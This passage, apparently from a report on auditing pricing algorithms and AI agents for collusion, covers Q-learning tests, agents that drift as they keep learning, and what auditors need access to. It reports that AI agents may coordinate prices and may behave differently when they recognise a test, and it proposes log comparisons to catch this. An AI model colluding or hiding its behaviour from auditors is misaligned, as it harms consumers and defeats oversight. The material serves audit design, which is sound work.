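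The test used 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, with each program choosing among 15 prices. The size of the bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. The auditor doesn't need to know costs, demand or even which prices are high. But the method can miss programs that punish forever, and there is no established cutoff for suspicion. It also quickly becomes impractical with more firms and longer memories, because the number of situations to check rises from 225 for two firms that remember one period to more than 11 million for three firms that remember two.

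A test on a frozen copy is also a poor guide to an agent that keeps learning. In the simulations in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), about 29% of forced price cuts were unprofitable when tested after 30,000 periods, and about 36% after 50,000. The same program could pass in one month and fail in another, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on copies saved at different dates.

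Agents may also behave differently because they are being tested. Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed its cars to hide their real emissions from inspectors. A language model might recognise a test without being designed to. Nakamura and colleagues used realistic, interactive tasks to make this less likely, but they didn't measure whether their models recognised the tests.

Logs of real decisions avoid this problem. An auditor can also present situations from the log to the copy and compare its answers with what the deployed agent did. If the two differ by more than the agent's normal randomness, the copy may be the wrong version or may have recognised the test.

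### What an auditor needs access to

| Method | Access to the agents | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one agent to compete | Working copies of the whole group, with their memories | The market's rules and conditions |
| Removing memory and foresight | The ability to retrain the whole group | The original training settings |
| Retraining one agent | A copy that can learn again, and frozen copies of its rivals | Records of past experiments, if rivals' copies are unavailable |
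| Mapping responses | Answers from every agent in every situation | What each agent can observe and remember |
| Auditing logged prices | None | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a narrow range for its cost |
| Measuring coalition advantage | None for past decisions | Every agent's options and choices, the scoring formula and a list of suspected groups |

A company that runs a whole team of agents already controls most of what these experiments need. When the agents belong to competitors, no single company can supply them all, and exchanging software for a test could itself help the competitors coordinate. A regulator or platform operator would have to collect copies of the agents and keep them confidential.

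A copy of a language-model agent has to include the exact model version, prompt, tools, notes and sampling settings. A company that rents its model can save everything except the model. Unless the supplier keeps old versions available to auditors, an update could make the experiment impossible before anyone suspects a problem.
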